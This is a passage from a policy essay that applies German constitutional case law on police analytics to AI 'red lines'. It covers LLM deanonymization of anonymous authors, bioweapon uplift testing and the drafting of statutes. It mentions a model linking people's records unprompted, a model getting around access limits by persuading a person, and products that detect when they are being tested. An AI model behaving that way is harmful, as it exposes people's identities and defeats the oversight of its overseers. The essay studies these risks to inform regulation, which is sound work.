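Defenders of the fourth premise can reply that the law has never required exact measurements, and that nobody can measure an "identifiable danger" either. Lawmakers can also put the burden of proof on developers, as *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes. The inference rulings give some support to this, since they required the party that wanted the power to justify it.

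On present evidence, the fourth premise holds for narrow abilities such as self-copying, where a tester can check whether a working copy exists. It holds less well for help with weapons, and hardly at all for general research ability.

### When one ability serves both sides

A virologist needs the same skill to grow a virus for a vaccine as to grow it for a weapon. Courts dealt with multi-purpose data by distinguishing between purposes, but a ban on the ability to grow the virus applies to both uses.

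The census judgment let statisticians keep general-purpose data behind a barrier, which suggests another approach. The equivalent for AI would be to regulate access instead of capability, by allowing a general-purpose model as long as a reliable barrier separates its dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

"The system" is also hard to define. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and notes that its boundary changes with tools, permissions and operating environments. A model that can only chat might stay below a red line on cyberattacks, then cross it once a customer lets it run programs on the internet. The developer would then have broken the law because of something the customer did.

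Lawmakers could avoid this by regulating connections instead. Some experts at the London meeting wanted to deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and to bar them from large financial and cloud computing services. These restrictions again form a list, which an inspector could check much as she would check a police platform. But the experts also recognized that a capable model might get around these limits by persuading a person to do what it cannot do itself.

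A reasonable reader could draw any of three conclusions from all this.

### A template for prohibition

The case for prohibition rests on the few absolute limits, such as Germany's 2010 ban on a complete record of how citizens use their freedoms. No promise of restraint could make such a record lawful, and nobody could have limited the encryption weakness in *Podchasov* to a few targets. Both points would apply if a company published the weights of a model that could help design a pandemic virus.

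Nobody appears to defend this reading in full. Rotenberg sees a red line for machine learning in the passenger data ruling, and Kelber wants red lines for police analysis, but neither extends these limits to weapons. Some experts in London proposed an outright ban on models that update their own weights in real time. Such models overlap with the self-learning systems that European courts have restricted, though the courts acted for a different reason.

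Anyone who holds this view would have to accept a short list of bans and resist pressure for exceptions. The London experts expected governments and companies to invoke national security to get around red lines, as France does to continue its data retention.

### A template for graded thresholds, and for who writes them

The rulings fit graded thresholds better than capability bans, because most of them already impose stricter requirements as a tool's reach grows. Companies' safety frameworks have a similar structure, as does *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. MAIAM objects that existing thresholds specify what developers must do but give little guidance on who may obtain a dangerous capability, and it proposes using the same thresholds to sort users into tiers of access. Amodei's proposed blocking power is also closer to this approach, because officials would judge each model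 by its risks. None of these proposals appears to derive from the inference cases.

The case law also implies that legislators must write the thresholds, because the German court wanted the basic limits in the statute, not in Hesse's internal practice. Some experts at the London meeting wanted regulators to hold companies to their own safety policies. That would be quick, but companies can rewrite those policies. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, announced new versions of two of the company's thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons, though the changes may well be improvements.

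In Germany, the state needs a statute that sets out the essentials when it restricts rights. This rule applies directly to capability bans, because stopping a company from releasing a model restricts the company's own rights. Parliament could name the dangerous abilities, the grounds for access and the testing body. An agency could then adjust the numerical thresholds every few months and publish its reasons, which would suit a technology that changes much faster than legislation.

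The drawback of a threshold for campaigners is that it always leaves a way to proceed. Someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, under pressure from a company that has already spent the money on development.

### The wrong body of law

A sceptic can accept everything the courts decided and still think it irrelevant to catastrophic AI risk, which involves private developers, strangers who may die, and harm that crosses borders. Druzin and colleagues start from the right to life instead. Other bodies of law have regulated dangerous technology directly.

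Nuclear licensing, the model that *AI governance through global red lines* prefers, puts the burden of proof where most advocates of red lines want it, and *Kalkar* shows that a German court will uphold such a standard. But reactor engineers can estimate how often a valve fails, and the post concedes that statistical error rates are not enough for AI, because attackers deliberately search for a prompt that works.

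Product safety law is more familiar to companies and already has regulators. Experts at the London meeting wanted AI systems for children to meet standards as strict as those for medicines, with independent audits and proof of safety before sale. Product regulators have also dealt with products that detect when they are being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected laboratory conditions and reduced emissions only then. Researchers had helped expose this by measuring exhaust on the road. EU law already banned such devices. However, a rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale does not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

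Of these models, only arms control has actually been used to ban capabilities. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty largely defines a weapon by its intended purpose, because many toxic chemicals have industrial uses. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a better precedent because it banned all the two countries' ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever their purpose or payload.

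The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted a capability that was harder to define. It allowed each side a small defence against long-range missiles and banned giving other weapons the same ability. The two sides could not agree on when an ordinary air defence missile had gained that ability. In 1997 negotiators settled on criteria that outsiders could observe, such as the speeds of the interceptor and of the targets in tests. That agreement never took effect, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. It left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

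A treaty on AI capabilities would also need something that outsiders can observe. The best candidate so far is large-scale computing. Some of the London experts suggested that companies disclose large AI workloads and that computing providers log them. These records would show where developers are training powerful models but not what the models can do, and they would miss more of these models as algorithms improve.

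## The German court's test applied to two AI capabilities

A legislator could ask the questions in the 2023 judgment on police software about almost any tool: what new knowledge or power it provides, what inputs and methods it uses, whom it exposes, and how anyone would find its mistakes. The answers determine how good the reasons for using the tool must be and which limits parliament must write itself. These questions work well for AI that identifies who wrote anonymous texts, but some of them have no useful answer for AI that helps people make biological weapons.

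### From guessing traits to naming people

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. The researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles and used nine models to guess eight traits, including age, income and place of birth. The best result was about 85 per cent correct, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The researchers labelled the profiles themselves, so "correct" means that the model's guess matched that of a careful human reader.

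Many people share the same age and city. By 2026, researchers were testing whether models could go further and identify a person by name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web access then identified 226 of them. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

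In a larger test, the system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000. When set so that 99 per cent of its matches were right, it found 45 per cent of the accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1 per cent. These rates probably overstate the danger to careful people, because users who link their accounts publicly are not trying hard to hide.

The figure is lower for a set of interviews about AI use at work, which Anthropic published without the participants' names. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports that 53 of the 1,250 transcripts led to a specific person or a small group. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, verified 43 matches in the same collection. So an agent could identify about three or four per cent of these people, although nobody knows how many matches it missed.

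To measure success properly, Wen and Li then generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. Of the 15 combinations of models and settings they tested, the best five named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of cases. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

In the newest results, a model identified authors without searching the web. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public. Given a single review and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55 per cent of the time. It also found the username behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users.

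Other models did much worse on the reviews. 一水's Chinese news report *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (2026) gives 22 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model.

A model's ability to identify an author by style depends largely on how much of that person's writing was in its training data. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 92 per cent of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, but of fewer than 2 per cent of texts by people it rated as unfamiliar. Nora Brandt, who has published nothing, is therefore fairly safe from being identified by her style. She is less safe if she writes in a forum about her separation and mentions a village 40 kilometres from town, a one-room flat and a ten-minute cycle to work. An agent with web access can combine such details to identify her, much as the five public records were combined in the earlier example.

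### Refusals, filters and deletion

Developers could train models to refuse, but Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refused. An explicit instruction to protect privacy had more effect, cutting average accuracy from 75 to 22 per cent on 143 of the artificial interviews, each chosen because at least one model had solved it. Two configurations stopped naming anyone. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still found the right name during its search in 62 per cent of cases, so the instruction mostly affected its answers to the user.

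Models can also identify people when nobody has asked them to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave models two ten-row tables, one of them anonymous, with one person in common. When asked only for an ordinary business analysis, Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25 per cent. A privacy instruction reduced these rates to 7 per cent for Claude and zero for GPT-5. But when a user asked about a named person, the same instruction cut the share of tasks Claude completed from 99 to 45 per cent. Because the tables were so small, such links would be harder to make in real data.

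People can try to disguise their texts instead. In Wen and Li's sample, at least one model still succeeded on 85 per cent of interviews after software had masked the names of people, places and organisations. Replacing revealing details with false ones halved average accuracy but made the text untrue. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) found that several rewriting tools made a negligible difference to whether a provider could work out who had written a prompt.

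None of these studies retrained a model without a person's writing, so they do not show that removing it from training works. The low scores for unfamiliar authors suggest that removal would help prevent recognition by style. It would not stop an agent from searching the web, and deleting old posts does not change a model already trained on them.

Safeguards have reduced how often models name people, but nobody has shown how to remove the ability from a capable model. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably detect misuse, because an attacker can split the work into harmless-looking requests to summarise, search and rank. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the provider's safeguards.

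### The court's questions about unmasking authors

Suppose a German police force wants to use such a model on anonymous posts. The new knowledge would be the writer's name, which would also connect them to everything else they wrote under the same pseudonym. The Federal Constitutional Court counts it in a measure's favour if the people affected remain anonymous, but the purpose of this measure is to identify them.

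A language model's inputs are hard to limit. Parliament can list the databases a police platform may use, but a language model also draws on whatever was in its training data. If the model can also search the web, its analysis would count as more intrusive, because the court treats an internet connection as an aggravating factor.

The police would often start with a text and no suspect, and this open kind of search worried the judges most. A government could reply that a good detective would notice the same clues, and Lermen and colleagues agree that models mainly reduce the cost of finding them. Under the judgment, purpose limitation may be enough if the police could realistically have reached the same result by hand. That might cover one threatening letter, but it is unlikely to cover thousands of forum posts, and no detective could recognise thousands of reviewers by their style.

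The people exposed include everyone whose texts the police submit, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and anyone the model names by mistake. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25 per cent confidence in an answer, it was right 87 per cent of the time. At that rate, 1,000 such answers would include about 130 wrong names. If Brandt were wrongly named, she would probably not know why officers were interested in her, and could hardly prove that she had not written an anonymous post. The reasons a model gives for its answer can be plausible even when the name is wrong.

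The court suggested that the state may need to monitor how complex software performs over time. Monitoring would be essential here because accuracy differs so much between models and between authors. An officer would also need evidence from another source before acting on a name.

An open search of this kind would fall under the strictest of the court's three levels, so the police would need an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as someone's life. A narrower law might only let them compare a ransom note with letters by three existing suspects. Either an identifiable danger or a particularly weighty interest could then be enough, but parliament would have to write the basic limits into the law, such as which texts the police may submit and whether the system may use the web. The police could settle and publish the technical details, including error rates for each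 version of the model. The court left open whether parliament must also write such limits into a law that requires the strictest threshold.

The test therefore fits closely, because the AI system infers a fact about a person from material that does not state it, which is what the judges feared police software would do. The main gap is that the judgment binds only the state, so a legislature would have to extend the result to companies and private users.

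### Three draft rules

A legislature could choose among the three forms of statute drafted below. The drafts are kept short, and a real statute would also need definitions and penalties.

- Use ban: "Nobody may use an AI system to identify the author of an anonymous text without the author's consent."
- Conditional threshold: "Police may use an AI system to identify the author of an anonymous text only if specific facts indicate a danger to life, limb or liberty and a court has agreed. Journalists may do so if they record an overriding public interest. Providers must block other requests."
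- Capability red line: "Nobody may release an AI system that can name the authors of more than 1 per cent of a secret set of anonymous texts, with or without web access."

| Who wants to unmask an author | Use ban | Conditional threshold | Capability red line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A journalist who suspects that a minister runs an anonymous smear campaign | Prohibited | Allowed, with recorded reasons | No lawfully released system can do it |
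| A police force looking for the author of a credible bomb threat | Prohibited | Allowed, with a court's approval | No lawfully released system can do it |
| A police force looking for the author of an insult | Prohibited | Prohibited | No lawfully released system can do it |
| A stalker running an open-weight model at home | Prohibited, but hard to detect | Prohibited, but no provider can block it | New releases stop, but existing copies remain |

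The use ban is easy to understand and would deter employers and other organisations that have something to lose. But it treats a reporter and a stalker alike, and most of those it covers could break it without anyone noticing. It would also need a rule for cases where a company's model links two customer records unasked, as Claude 4.5 did, because it would be unfair to punish the analyst who requested an ordinary sales report.

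The capability red line would cover every model whose conference-review results are reported above, even DeepSeek's. A legislature that did not want to halt the release of frontier models would have to raise the limit, but a limit of 60 per cent would allow all of them. The score also depends on whose texts are in the set. A model might identify half of a group of prominent scientists from their texts but nobody in a group of teenagers, so the legislature would have to specify whom the law is meant to protect.

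Developers would also struggle to comply with the red line, because the knowledge that lets a model trained on a novelist's work discuss her style also helps it recognise an anonymous story by her. The red line's advantage is that it applies before release, which is the only time a law can effectively regulate an open-weight model.

The conditional threshold is closest to the court's reasoning and seems the best of the three rules for models that companies run on their own servers. It distinguishes good reasons from bad ones and makes the provider responsible for blocking requests. Its exception for journalists needs care, since anyone can claim to be one. None of the rules would stop a foreign government from using a downloaded model to find a dissident or a journalist's source, which is one of the most serious harms Lermen and colleagues discuss.

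### Help with making a biological weapon

Companies describe this capability in different ways. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. OpenAI measures its "High" level in biology against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers how much expected harm the model's help adds compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft rates the risk as low if a model does not respond to questions about such weapons, or gives only public information.

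Under Microsoft's wording, a model could contain dangerous knowledge and still count as low-risk because it refuses requests for that knowledge. OpenAI's wording is better suited to a red line on a capability, since its testers are supposed to look for what an attacker could get out of the model.

Public evidence on how much models help novices make weapons is less direct than the evidence on anonymous authors. Nobody can ethically test whether novices succeed, so researchers use substitutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, Anthropic measured how much access to the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and gave it standard questions on laboratory biology. In the same period, OpenAI judged that its deep research system, without safeguards, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

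OpenAI's cautious rating of ChatGPT agent and Anthropic's separation of Fable from Mythos suggest that the companies take the danger seriously, but they are only indirect evidence of what a beginner could achieve. A model may explain a method well to a user who lacks the materials or keeps failing in the lab. Tests on 2025 models are also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

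### Where the court's questions stop working

The model works from scientific literature and infers nothing about the people it endangers, so excluding data about witnesses or limiting access to phone records would not protect them. Anyone an outbreak could reach is at risk, even if they have no connection to the model, its user or its training data.

The question about mistakes also has a different meaning for pathogens. In police work, a wrong result can harm an innocent person, whereas a wrong answer to someone seeking help with a pathogen may prevent harm. The mistake to worry about is a safety test that fails to detect that a model can give such help.

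The biggest problem is the threshold, because a danger to someone's life is a reason to allow the police analysis but is the reason to withhold the AI's help. It would be absurd to release the model once specific facts pointed to an attack, and restricting it only at that point would be too late, since a developer usually cannot know which of its millions of users is planning one.

The state also does not interfere with anyone's rights when a company builds such a model, so the potential victims would have to rely on the state's duty to protect them.

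### What legislators could still take from the judgment

Four parts of the judgment remain useful because they concern how to write a rule for a powerful and changing technology.

Lawmakers should write the rule for the capabilities they can expect. The court assessed the police laws as if future software already existed. A statute on biological help should likewise cover a model connected to laboratory equipment, even if most users only chat with it today. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 is useful for the same reason. If testers compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the line.

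The judgment also requires stricter conditions as a tool's reach grows. Reach depends on the data and methods for a police tool, and for a biological model it could depend on who can use it and whether the developer can withdraw it. An approved vaccine laboratory might get full access if the provider keeps records. A service open to the public might need safeguards that outside testers have failed to break. Publishing the weights would require the strongest evidence, because nobody can recall the copies. A legislature might reasonably decide that no condition is enough and set a red line against releasing them.

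Parliament should also set the basic limits itself. Existing AI rules do this only in part. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and describe how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Both let the developer choose the threshold. A statute that followed the German court would at least name the kinds of weapons, the skill level of the person receiving help, and the body that decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

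Finally, authorities should publish the technical detail. The court required this partly because people cannot sue over an analysis they never learn about. Future victims of an outbreak cannot sue either, so the same concern applies here. An agency could publish its test methods, pass marks and reasons, but it would have to keep some questions and results secret because publishing them might show developers how to pass the test or attackers what to ask.

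The court's test best fits the identification of authors, but a ban on that ability would be hard to define and would cover most leading models. Awkwardly for advocates of red lines, the test offers the least support for a ban concerning biological weapons, where the case for one is stronger because a single misuse could kill many people.

| Question from the judgment | Identifying anonymous authors | Helping to make biological weapons |
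| --- | --- | --- |
| What new knowledge or power results? | A name, and a link to everything written under the pseudonym | Skills that most beginners lack |
| From what inputs? | Ordinary texts, training data and the web | Scientific knowledge, with no need for personal data |
| By what methods? | Recognising style and combining details | Explaining, planning and correcting a user's mistakes |
| Who is exposed? | Authors, and people whom the model wrongly names | Anyone whom an outbreak could reach |
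| How do errors come to light? | Independent evidence and monitoring of error rates | Outside attempts to find abilities that the developer's tests missed |
| What threshold follows? | For open police searches, an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest | None directly; conditions could depend on users, safeguards and whether the developer can withdraw the model |
| Who must write the rule? | Parliament, with published technical rules from the authorities | Parliament, by analogy, with some test material kept secret |
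| Which form of rule fits best? | A conditional threshold | Conditions on access, and possibly a red line on publishing the weights |
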